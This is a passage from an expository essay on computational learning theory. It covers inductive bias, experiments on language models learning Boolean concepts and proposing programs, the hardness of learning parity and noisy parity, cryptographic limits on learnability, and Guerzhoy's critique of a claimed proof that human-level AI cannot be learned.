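This is consistent with the finite-class bound. With 100 switches there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible rules, and if H contained all of them, the bound would require more examples than there are combinations of switch positions. The 8,800 examples were enough only because H was restricted to short programs, which is an inductive bias.

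The theorem also does not forbid learning from text. It gives every possible rule equal weight, and nearly all possible rules are patternless tables that nobody could write down. The rules people write about have patterns. Learning a hard concept depends on whether the learner's inductive biases happen to favour it.

### An invented word for a number of apples

Language models seem to favour simple concepts when they learn from a prompt. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, gave models an invented word, "bnik", and 20 examples of its use. In one example, Alice has 3 of the 10 apples, and the answer to whether she has "bnik" of the apples is no. In another, she has 10 of the 15 apples, and the answer is yes. The model then had to decide whether "bnik" applied to a new pair of numbers.

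Each meaning of "bnik" was a formula made of comparisons, multiplication, "and" and "or". Wang and colleagues measured its Boolean complexity by counting the operators in its shortest form. "Less than 5" has a complexity of 1, and "between 5 and 10" has a complexity of 3, because it uses two comparisons and an "and". They discarded any formula that gave nearly the same answers as a simpler one, because otherwise a model that had learned only "more than 5" would have scored almost perfectly on "more than 5 but not 7".

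They tested 18 concepts at each level of complexity on four models. As complexity rose from 1 to 5, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B, a larger Alibaba model. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96, although with only five levels the result for the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance. The psychologist Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that people also find concepts with longer minimal formulas harder to learn.

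The experiment used a single prompt template and models from 2024. It also can't show whether models favour phrases such as "less than 5" because they are simple or because they are far more common in human writing than formulas with five operators.

### Letting a language model propose the programs

If pretraining gives a model useful preferences, the model could replace blind enumeration. Singhal and colleagues tested this idea with a method they first called LLM-ERM, in October 2025, and later renamed LLM-PV, for "propose and verify". (ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data.)

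The method starts with 200 labelled examples. The language model receives 100 of them and proposes up to five short Python functions that might explain the labels. A separate program runs each function on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. No parameters change, and the model never receives the scores of its earlier proposals.

If each proposal has a probability p of being good, the search takes about 1/p attempts, however many programs exist. Checking the proposals takes few examples. The 100 held-out examples played no part in the proposals, so the finite-class bound applies with |H| = 5. A proposal that makes no mistakes on them has an error of at most (ln 5 + ln 100) / 100, or about 6%, with 99% confidence. The bound for all short programs gives no guarantee with so few examples.

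Singhal and colleagues used 13 yes-or-no tasks with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. They compared the method with networks of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which they trained on the same 200 examples, either from scratch or from a pretrained model. The table gives the accuracy on new inputs for nine of the tasks. Most inputs are 100-bit strings, and inputs that are numbers have 100 digits.

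| Task | Best trained network | GPT-5 proposals, without tools | GPT-5 proposals, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones in the whole string | 52.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Odd number of ones in ten hidden positions | 51.3% | 50.4% | 100% |
| String contains 10101010 | 59.4% | 64.7% | 100% |
| String is a palindrome | 51.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Two kinds of brackets, written in bits, balance | 52.7% | 79.9% | 100% |
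| Odd number of ones after one update of rule 30 | 50.8% | 50.2% | 100% |
| Number is prime | 58.9% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Number is prime after adding 47 | 60.3% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Odd number of ones in the SHA-256 hash | 51.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

When it could write and run code, GPT-5-Thinking reached 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. On primes, the networks scored lower than the schoolbook test for divisibility by 3 would. All the numbers ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and about a third of the composite ones were divisible by 3, so calling a number composite if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and prime otherwise, would score about 67%. Even after 100,000 examples, the 75-million-parameter network had reached only 59.9%.

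In another test, the training examples were 10 symbols long and the test inputs were up to 100. The networks' accuracy fell towards 50% as the inputs grew, while the proposed programs remained 100% accurate on several tasks.

Asking for a program made a large difference. When GPT-5-Thinking saw the labelled examples and labelled each new input directly, it got 62% on primes and 79% on the ten hidden positions, even with tools. Two automated systems that used GPT-5-Thinking to build standard machine-learning predictors stayed close to chance on most tasks.

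The figure of five proposals understates the search, however, because the model could spend up to 20 minutes on each one, forming and testing its own hypotheses. On the prime task, one recorded attempt began with simple rules about digits, then tried remainders after division, which fitted most of the examples. It ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast method for recognising primes. The model followed partial progress, much as gradient descent does, but it moved between whole ideas.

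### Had the model already read about these tasks?

Textbooks and programming sites have explained the Miller–Rabin test for decades, so GPT-5 didn't invent it. Parity, palindromes and balanced brackets are just as familiar. This makes the comparison with the small networks uneven, because GPT-5 had already learned from a vast corpus, whereas networks trained from scratch had little evidence beyond the 200 examples. For most of these tasks, GPT-5 only had to recognise which well-known idea the examples illustrated, as GPT-4 had to recognise Paris from its distances.

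The ten hidden positions are harder to explain as something the model had read. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and the model can't have read which ones the experimenters had drawn at random. In its recorded attempt, it treated the examples as a system of linear equations, a method it had probably learned from reading, and computed the answer with code. Without tools, it scored 50.4%.

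Familiarity alone wasn't enough either. Three open models of 30 to 33 billion parameters, running without tools, scored about 50% on palindromes, a concept they had surely read about many times. The labels in the last task came from SHA-256, one of the most widely used functions in computing, and a few lines of Python would have produced them all. But SHA-256's output looks random, so the examples gave no hint of the function, and no model found it.

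Adding 47 before testing for primes makes the correct program only a few characters longer, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 80.6%. Across five wordings of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 86.7%. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often discovers a computational structure that carries over to a changed task. It is also evidence that a slight change to the familiar task lowers accuracy, since the exact rule would have scored 100%.

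They also tried five ordinary prediction tasks, such as telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and rescaled the inputs to make the data harder for the model to recognise. The method did about as well as standard techniques. On the mushrooms, for example, it scored 72.2%, and the best standard technique scored 70.8%. These tasks may have no short exact rule to find, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the model's familiarity with the data.

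*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) checked for memorised answers more directly. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the starting programs for a search over programs that control a simulated robot. They then compared the model's release date with the availability of the best programs and questioned the model about the tasks. Such checks can show that a model hasn't memorised a particular solution, but it may still have read about the ideas behind it. A stricter test needs rules that nobody has written about, which puzzle collections such as ARC aim to provide.

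Singhal and colleagues expect p to fall as the target program becomes longer or less like what the model has read, and they leave the question of when p stays high enough to future work. For a concept in every textbook, five attempts may be enough. If p fell to 64⁻²⁰, the language model would be no faster than enumeration.

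## Are there short rules that no efficient learner can find from examples?

Parity, the rule behind the lamp with 100 switches, is the standard example of a rule that is easy to state and hard to find. Each string of n bits is labeled 1 if a hidden set of positions holds an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to work out the hidden set.

### One wrong position

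Suppose the strings have six bits and the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 5. The table shows six strings, their labels and the predictions of a learner that guessed positions 2, 3 and 6.

| String | Ones at 2, 3 and 5 | Label | Ones at 2, 3 and 6 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011010 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 110001 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 101100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010110 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110011 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
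| 001111 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The guess includes two of the three hidden positions but predicts only three of the six labels correctly. The guess and the rule both count positions 2 and 3, but one also counts position 5 and the other position 6, so they agree exactly when bits 5 and 6 are equal. In random strings this happens half the time, so the guess would do no better on a million of them.

The same thing happens with any wrong guess. Positions that are in both the guessed set and the correct set cancel out, so the prediction is right only if the positions that are in only one set hold an even number of ones, which they do half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner therefore can't tell from the accuracy of its guess which positions are correct until all of them are.

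The number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the hidden set. For strings of 100 bits:

| Hidden positions | Possible sets | Fewest examples that could identify one | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 18 | less than a millisecond |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | about 5 hours |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 97 | 3 trillion years |

The third column follows because each label provides at most one bit of information. As with short programs, the difficulty is in searching for the rule.

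### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns's statistical query model, introduced in the 1990s, makes this difficulty precise. The learner chooses averages to query, such as how often bit 2 and the label are both 1, and receives answers that may each be off by up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. With real data, a learner can estimate such an average to within about τ from roughly 1/τ² examples, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. The model covers many current machine-learning techniques, according to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020).

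In the six-bit example, bit 2 and the label are both 1 in 25% of all strings. The figure would also be 25% if the hidden positions were 1, 4 and 6, so knowing it doesn't help a learner find the hidden positions. The same is true of the answer to any other question about one or two bits and the label.

A theorem from 1994, which Reyzin explains, turns this into a lower bound. If a family contains d rules that are almost uncorrelated with one another, a statistical learner needs at least

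(dτ² − 1) / 2

queries to predict noticeably better than chance. There is a short proof for parity. Write labels as +1 and −1, so that the correlation between two functions is the average of their product. The part of a query that depends on the hidden rule amounts to asking how strongly the rule correlates with some function h, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of h's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with h. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer.

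Suppose the learner keeps receiving zeros. With a tolerance of 0.01, each zero rules out at most 10,000 candidates. For three hidden positions among 100, 17 queries might be enough. Ten hidden positions require about 1.7 billion queries, and 50 require about 10²⁵. The argument holds however the learner chooses its queries, and it doesn't assume P ≠ NP. As *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) notes, it limits the learner's running time rather than the number of examples needed to determine the rule.

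Gradient descent nearly fits this model, because each step averages a correction over a batch of examples. Barak and colleagues note that if those averages contain a constant amount of noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs on any network grows like n raised to a power proportional to k, the number of hidden positions.

However, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient method can learn, including parity, if it uses very small batches and starts from a specially constructed network. The construction in effect builds another learning algorithm into the starting network. Language models start from random parameters and train on large batches, so we can infer little about them from this result.

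### How networks learn small parities

On small problems, ordinary networks come close to the limit for statistical learners. Barak and colleagues trained them on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions, using 15 network configurations and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four step sizes led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The largest problem, with 30 bits and four hidden positions, had 27,405 possible sets of hidden positions.

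The error stayed near 50% for most of the training, then suddenly fell to zero. Two results suggest that this drop was not a lucky find in a random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have finished early, but none in a million finished much earlier than usual. The training time also depended mostly on the network's starting parameters, and hardly at all on which examples it saw.

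Barak and colleagues found that the network had been making progress that the error didn't show. A single artificial neuron that gives every bit the same weight responds to whether most of the bits are ones. This majority vote correlates slightly with the parity of a few bits, and the correlation shrinks as the parity includes more bits. The correction to a weight depends on a parity of k − 1 bits if the position is hidden, and k + 1 bits if it isn't. The hidden positions therefore receive slightly larger corrections, and repeated steps amplify the difference.

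Ignoring constant factors, the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. With 100 bits and four hidden positions, the difference is about one in a thousand, and detecting it takes about a million examples. With ten hidden positions, it is about one in a billion and takes about 10¹⁸ examples to detect. The gradient therefore offers some guidance, unlike the accuracy of a guess, but this guidance fades exponentially as the number of hidden positions grows. The network that Singhal and colleagues trained on ten hidden positions had only 100,000 examples, which helps explain why it did no better than chance.

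The theory covers only some of the networks in the experiments, and the scaling got worse on larger problems. Making the networks wider brought diminishing returns, which is further evidence against random search, because a wider network searching at random would get more tries at once. The experiments still show that a network can be learning even when its loss has stopped falling.

### Adding examples together

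Noiseless parity has a fast solution that statistical learners can't use. Adding the first, third and fourth strings in the six-bit table (011010, 101100 and 010110) one position at a time, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives 100000. The parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, so the labels add in the same way, and the label of 100000 is 1 + 1 + 0 = 0. The only 1 in that string is at position 1, so position 1 isn't in the hidden set. Other combinations of the six strings determine the remaining positions.

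Gaussian elimination, the method students learn for solving linear equations, finds these combinations systematically. It takes roughly n³ steps for n bits, or about a million for 100 bits, whether three positions are hidden or 50. GPT-5 recovered ten hidden positions this way when it could run code.

Gaussian elimination can learn parity because it combines individual examples and relies on every label being correct. Averaging over examples discards this information. The lower bound therefore applies to learners that use only averages, and doesn't show that parity can't be learned.

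### A few wrong labels

Elimination fails if some of the labels are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, explain why. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a sum of three labels is right 56% of the time, and a sum of ten is right 50.05% of the time. Elimination on 100 bits typically adds up about 50 examples, which leaves an advantage over a coin flip of less than one part in a quadrillion.

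Blum and colleagues found a way to use shorter sums, but it needs many more examples. Their method collects about 134 million examples and splits each 100-bit string into four blocks of 25 bits. It sorts the examples by their last block and adds pairs that match there, which turns that block into zeros. It then does the same for the next two blocks. Each remaining string is a sum of only eight original examples and has 1s only in its first block. There is a good chance that one of these strings has its only 1 at position 1, and its label is right 50.2% of the time. Repeating the procedure about a million times shows whether position 1 is in the hidden set, and shifting the strings allows the same test for the other positions.

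This takes on the order of 10¹⁴ examples, which is far better than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ sets. But the computation required still grows almost exponentially, as 2 to the power of a multiple of n/log n. Nobody knows an efficient method for noisy parity, and most researchers believe that none exists. Barak and colleagues add that even a tiny amount of noise seems to make small hidden sets hard to find, with the computation again growing like n to a power proportional to k.

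Noise also connects parity to learning from human writing, which is full of mistakes. Kearns proved that any rule a learner can find efficiently through statistical queries can also be learned efficiently when some labels are wrong at random. Averaging lets gradient descent tolerate wrong answers on web pages, but it also keeps gradient descent from finding rules by elimination. A few learners can tolerate noise and still learn rules that statistical queries can't find efficiently. Blum and colleagues showed that their method does this for noisy parities confined to slightly more than log n positions.

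### Why secure codes imply unlearnable rules

Cryptography provides evidence that no efficient learner can find certain short rules from examples. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key that turns each input into an output. Anyone with the key can run it quickly, but without the key, no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from coin flips, even after seeing many inputs and their outputs.

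Suppose a learner could look at some of these pairs and predict new outputs with 51% accuracy. It could then be used to tell the function from coin flips, which nobody can predict that well. If the function is secure, no efficient learner can reach that accuracy, even though a few hundred one-bit outputs are almost certainly enough to determine a 128-bit key. Valiant pointed out this consequence in his 1984 paper on the theory of learning. GPT-5's failure to recognise SHA-256 from its outputs is consistent with it, although SHA-256 has no key.

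This argument, unlike the statistical query bound, assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which nobody has proved. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a short, fast program that fits any set of examples, whenever one existed, and no code of this kind would be secure. Most cryptographers are confident that P doesn't equal NP, because decades of attempts to break the best codes have failed.

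### A two-number memory

A rule can be hard to learn even when the model that carries it out is tiny. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied simple sequence models with a memory of d numbers. For each token, the model multiplies its memory by a matrix that depends on the token and its place in the sequence, and the result determines the probabilities for the next token.

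They proved that such a model can produce noisy parity with a memory of just two numbers. The sequence consists of n random bits followed by a label. The memory starts at (1, 0), which means that the hidden positions have held an even number of ones so far. A one at a hidden position swaps the two numbers, and any other bit leaves them unchanged. After the last bit, the model assigns a high probability to a label of 1 if the memory is (0, 1) and a low probability if it is (1, 0).

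If noisy parity is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient learner can recover such a model from its output. But Golowich and colleagues also proved that a learner can efficiently build a close copy if it can choose any beginning of a sequence and see the model's exact probabilities for the next token. With parity, for example, suppose the model assigns a 10% probability to the label 1 after 100 zeros. If changing the first bit to 1 raises this to 90%, the first position is in the hidden set. Testing every bit this way takes 101 queries, including the one for all zeros.

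A scientist who can run experiments is in a similar position to this second learner, but a language model in pretraining has only the text people wrote. Still, the result concerns the worst case. Golowich and colleagues found that the predictions of real language models, which did learn from ordinary text, come close to a version of this mathematical form with a larger memory.

### Learning to generate

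Most of these theorems concern predicting labels, whereas a language model produces text. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) analyses how hard it is to learn to generate strings. In the paper's setting, a hidden rule divides all n-bit strings into valid and invalid ones, as a compiler does with Python programs. The learner sees only random valid strings. It must produce a generator whose output is close to a random choice among all valid strings, including those the learner hasn't seen.

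When valid strings are rare, a generator is held to a stricter standard than a classifier. If only one string in a billion is valid, a classifier that rejects every string is almost never wrong, but it is useless for generating valid ones. Generating random strings and keeping those that a nearly correct classifier accepts might mean discarding a billion strings for each one kept.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe a method that avoids this. It starts with any rule that accepts all the examples, though this rule may accept far too many other strings. It then generates strings from the rule and can treat them as counterexamples, since most are invalid. Next, it finds another rule that accepts the real examples and rejects the counterexamples, and keeps only strings that pass both rules. Each round at least halves the set of accepted strings, so about n rounds bring it near the right size.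 A further learning stage removes most of the remaining errors.

Every step needs an efficient subroutine, including one that can draw random strings satisfying several rules at once. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that being able to draw strings satisfying any single rule is not always enough. There is a family of rules for which a computer can efficiently find a rule that fits labelled examples, draw random strings that satisfy any single known rule, and learn from statistical queries. Even so, no efficient learner can learn to generate for this family from valid examples alone.

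The assumption concerns digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but only the owner of a secret key can produce one. A program that read many signed messages and then wrote new ones with valid signatures would be forging them. If cryptographic one-way functions exist, the rules that are hard for generation also differ from those that are hard for prediction. Some rules are then easy to learn to generate examples from, even though no efficient learner can predict their labels one by one with few mistakes when an adversary chooses the order.

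All of this assumes the target is chosen uniformly at random from the valid strings. Human writing is far from uniformly random, and a language model can be useful while covering only a small part of it.

### Lattices, random numbers and the Collatz sequence

Networks sometimes succeed on problems that fall between small parities and secure codes in difficulty. Researchers at Meta and their colleagues have studied one of these, learning with errors, since 2022 in a series of papers that began with *SALSA*. The problem resembles noisy parity. Each example contains a list of n random numbers and a result. To compute the result, one multiplies each random number by the matching number in a secret list, adds up the products and a small error, and takes the remainder after division by a large number. The researchers used secrets made up of zeros and a few ones, a weaker variant than the ones in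 current encryption standards.

The first transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on this problem recovered secrets with up to four ones among as many as 128 positions. About 11 million secrets have exactly four ones in 128 positions. A 2023 follow-up, *SALSA PICANTE*, reached 60 ones among 350 positions, which allows more than 10⁶⁸ secrets. A 2024 paper, *Salsa Fresca*, reached 1,024 positions, still with secrets that were mostly zeros. The networks did this without searching through every candidate. Much of the improvement came from an established mathematical method that first combined the examples into new ones whose numbers were less evenly spread, which gave the networks a pattern to learn from.

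Ordinary random-number generators, which are designed for simulations rather than secrecy, also leave patterns that a learner can exploit. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Tao and colleagues trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which multiply the last number by one constant, add another and keep the remainder after division by m. The transformers learned to continue sequences whose constants they had never seen, for m up to 2³² when m was fixed and up to 2¹⁶ when m was also new.

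The networks worked on the numbers digit by digit. If m is a power of two, the last binary digit repeats after at most two numbers, the last two digits after at most four, and so on. A network can lower its loss by learning the last digit, then go on to the next. In a second paper from 2025, Tao and Barkeshli trained transformers on generators that also scramble the digits. The transformers succeeded for m up to 2²², but from 2²⁰ on, training had to include examples with smaller values of m.

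*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) tests a network on the Collatz sequence, which replaces an odd number u with (3u + 1)/2 and an even number u with u/2. A "long step" starts at an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. From 7, the sequence goes to 11, 17 and 26, then down to 13, so the long step takes 7 to 13. The network has to predict the number at the end of the long step without writing out the numbers in between.

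Accuracy depended on the base in which the numbers were written. It reached 99.7% in base 24 and base 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. In every base, the networks learned one class of inputs after another. They were almost perfect on the classes they had learned and got less than 1% of the others right. The classes correspond to the last binary digits of the input, which determine how many times each operation repeats. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and its three final ones mean three upward steps. In over 90% of their errors, the networks did the arithmetic correctly but repeated the operations the wrong number of times.

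In each of these three cases, either the problem already split into parts that each lowered the loss when learned, or the researchers changed the data so that it did. The models were also small, and each was trained on a vast number of examples of a single task. A corpus of human writing is unlikely to contain millions of worked Collatz steps in base 24.

### Do hard concepts behave like parity?

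Parity is hard for statistical learners partly because each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Suppose instead that each of the 100 switches is up only 10% of the time. With ten connected switches, a guess that gets nine right and one wrong now predicts the lamp 82% of the time, because the wrong switch and the one it replaced are usually both down. A guess with eight right and two wrong is correct 70% of the time. Guesses closer to the right answer again predict better, so a learner can find the set one switch at a time. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are favourable in ways like this.

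Human writing is far from uniform. It probably offers many footholds of this kind, because common words, easy cases and worked examples turn up much more often than they would by chance. The concepts in it are also ones that somebody found in limited time. Those people could run experiments and choose their own questions, which a learner can't do with a fixed corpus, but they then wrote down what they found. The lower bounds apply to a learner that has to infer a rule from labelled examples, not to one that can read "the lamp depends on switches 4, 17 and 62".

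Many ordinary kinds of rule can encode parity. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, and Reyzin shows that seven questions are enough to encode a parity of three bits. Larger trees can encode larger parities, so no statistical learner can efficiently learn all decision trees. The same is true of finite automata, the simple machines that programmers use to recognise patterns in text. These proofs don't show that a typical decision tree is hard to learn, because they rely on only a few hard cases. Barak and colleagues leave open how often practical tasks in language and programming contain parity-like searches.

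A parity-like problem sometimes becomes easy when the learner gets part of the solution. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) used this in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* to teach a small language model a chain of parities that it had failed to learn from supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning.

A learner that improves in small steps can make progress on recognizing primes, unlike on parity. Testing for divisibility by 3 scores about 67% on 100-digit numbers. Adding 7 raises the score to about 71%, and using every prime below 1,000 raises it to about 90%. But these steps only lengthen the list of divisors, and completing that list for a 100-digit number would mean checking every prime up to 10⁵⁰. The Miller–Rabin test relies on a different idea, about remainders of large powers, which a learner can't reach by adding divisors.

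## Has it been proved that human-level thinking cannot be learned from data?

The rules in the lower bounds for parity and secret codes are artificial, and nobody has shown that human thought contains anything like them. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much bolder claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that building a system with human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, even with perfect data and any present or future learning method.

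### An engineer with perfect data

The engineer in their thought experiment is the fictional Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s, such as a question, with something a person might do in that situation, such as give an answer. The situation is written as n bits and the behaviour as m bits. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. Ingenia has to produce a program A that is at most K bits long. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, so at least one program behaves as people do.

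The program doesn't have to be good. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those a person might show in situation s. A program that acts at random does something human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), the learning method finds a program for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

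Suppose each situation is described by 100 bits (n = 100) and there are 1,024 possible behaviours, four of which are human-like. A behaviour chosen at random is then human-like 0.39% of the time. If δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n², Ingenia needs a program whose behaviour is human-like 0.40% of the time, and the method has to find such a program in only one of every 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia Theorem is that no efficient method can do it.

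### Perfect, or no better than a coin flip

The proof relies on an earlier result about a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a size limit k and a way to draw examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. One of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program M of at most k bits is always right: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. Every program M of at most k bits is close to guessing: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

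The solver must tell which case holds. With γ = 1/2 and 400 bits, the best program in case 2 beats a coin flip by only about one in a million, so the difference between the cases is nearly as large as it could be.

Even so, Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. The proof answered a question that had been open since 1990, and it holds even if case 2 also rules out somewhat longer programs and programs with unlimited running time. Because the proof uses random choices, it shows that no efficient method, even a randomized one, solves the problem unless efficient randomized methods exist for every problem in NP.

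In the hard cases Hirahara constructed, the perfect program computes a parity of some of the input bits. Gaussian elimination quickly finds a parity that fits the examples, but it is hard to decide whether a program of only k bits could also fit them.

This limits what the theorem covers. A parity of n bits takes about n bits to write down, one for each position. If k were slightly larger than that, elimination could tell the two cases apart. If some parity fits enough examples, it is case 1, and otherwise it is case 2. In these hard cases, then, the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Language models, by contrast, are far larger than any prompt they receive. Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.5 trillion bits of parameters.

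Without the size limit, some rules would still be unlearnable if secure codes exist, but that assumption is stronger than the one behind Hirahara's theorem. Hirahara describes serious obstacles to proving NP-hardness for learners that may output any efficient program.

### From one problem to the other

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

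1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 1/2.
2. Run the learning method on examples from the given source, which produces a program A.
3. Test A on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

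Suppose x has 100 bits, δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/100, and γ is 1/2. In case 1, each run has at least a 1% probability of producing a program that is right 51% of the time, so the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. In case 2, no program of the permitted size is right more than about 50.1% of the time. A test on a million fresh examples measures accuracy to within about 0.05 percentage points, so checking whether the best program scores above 50.5% almost always shows which case holds.

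All this takes polynomial time. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no existing AI system has solved the problem, because each came from a procedure that finished in a reasonable time or that somebody stopped early. They conclude that these systems, which they call "decoys", must be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they seem, and that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it hard enough. They apply the same argument to single abilities such as language or reasoning. They also apply it to plans for building a mind piece by piece, arguing that if making the pieces and putting them together were both tractable, making the whole would be tractable too.

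They also use the theorem against claims that human-level AI is inevitable. They say that being sure a search will succeed requires a procedure that provably finishes in realistic time. This is a fair demand, and companies that promise human-level AI haven't met it. But the lack of such a guarantee doesn't prove that the search will fail.

### Which distribution?

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. A version of his critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof.

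Guerzhoy points out that the letter D has two meanings in the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, such as strings labelled by a hidden parity. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on those strings, and then we cannot tell from the program it produces in step 2 which case holds. The appendix avoids this gap by requiring a method that works "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with that requirement, but the method must then be able to learn any efficiently computable rule from examples.

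The theorem therefore means that every efficient method fails on some distribution. It doesn't follow that every efficient method fails on human behaviour, which is the headline claim. Researchers have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some efficient rules are probably unlearnable.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because its general type is NP-complete. Satisfiability is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. It is NP-complete in general, but a fast method exists for lists in which each condition involves only two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list.

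He also tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "human behaviour" with "correct label" changes none of the mathematical steps, because none of them depends on facts about people. The proof would then show that nobody can train a program to classify ImageNet photographs, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network to do this in 2012.

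Guerzhoy also gives an easier example, in case a defender of the proof replies that ImageNet really is intractable and the 2012 network was lucky. The task is to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A few lines of code can learn to do that, yet the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because real engineers have messier data than Ingenia. But they also let D be any distribution, which makes Ingenia's task harder. For example, learning a secret code from perfect records can be much harder than learning to take café orders from poor ones.

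### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically. The only mathematical condition in the original proof is that a computer can efficiently draw examples from the distribution D. Guerzhoy notes that this condition allows distributions full of strings that no person would write. It also allows a population that answers every question with the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256.

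Complexity theory is also of little use for showing that any single distribution is hard to learn, because for one fixed target there is always a fast "learner" that ignores the data and prints the right program. Hardness results need a family of possible targets, any of which might be the real one. A repaired proof would have to identify the family that human behaviour belongs to and show that this family contains enough hard members.

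One possible repair uses the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption. Some part of human behaviour would then be as hard to predict as a code. Guerzhoy has several answers to this:

- It is far from clear that people can run every algorithm. Working memory is small, so for anything long they use pen and paper. If the data include what they wrote along the way, learning may become much easier.
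- If the data leave out the intermediate steps or the secret key, learning may be impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. He gives the example of a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Nobody who lacks the key can predict the output.
- People may mostly run algorithms that somebody has already written down. If Python code for those algorithms is also in the training data, the learner doesn't have to infer them from inputs and outputs.

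The one-time pad also fails as a counterexample because every coded message of the right length is equally likely, so a person might have written any of them. A program that produced random text of that length would already count as human-like.

Inductive bias is a further difficulty for the proof. No learner does well on every possible rule, but a learner can still suit one particular kind of data. The 2012 ImageNet network was convolutional, meaning that it detected the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a design that suits human behaviour equally well, but he argues that this would be a fact about the world, which a proof for arbitrary distributions can't establish. Children learn to behave like people within a few years, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases, although nobody knows how to copy them.

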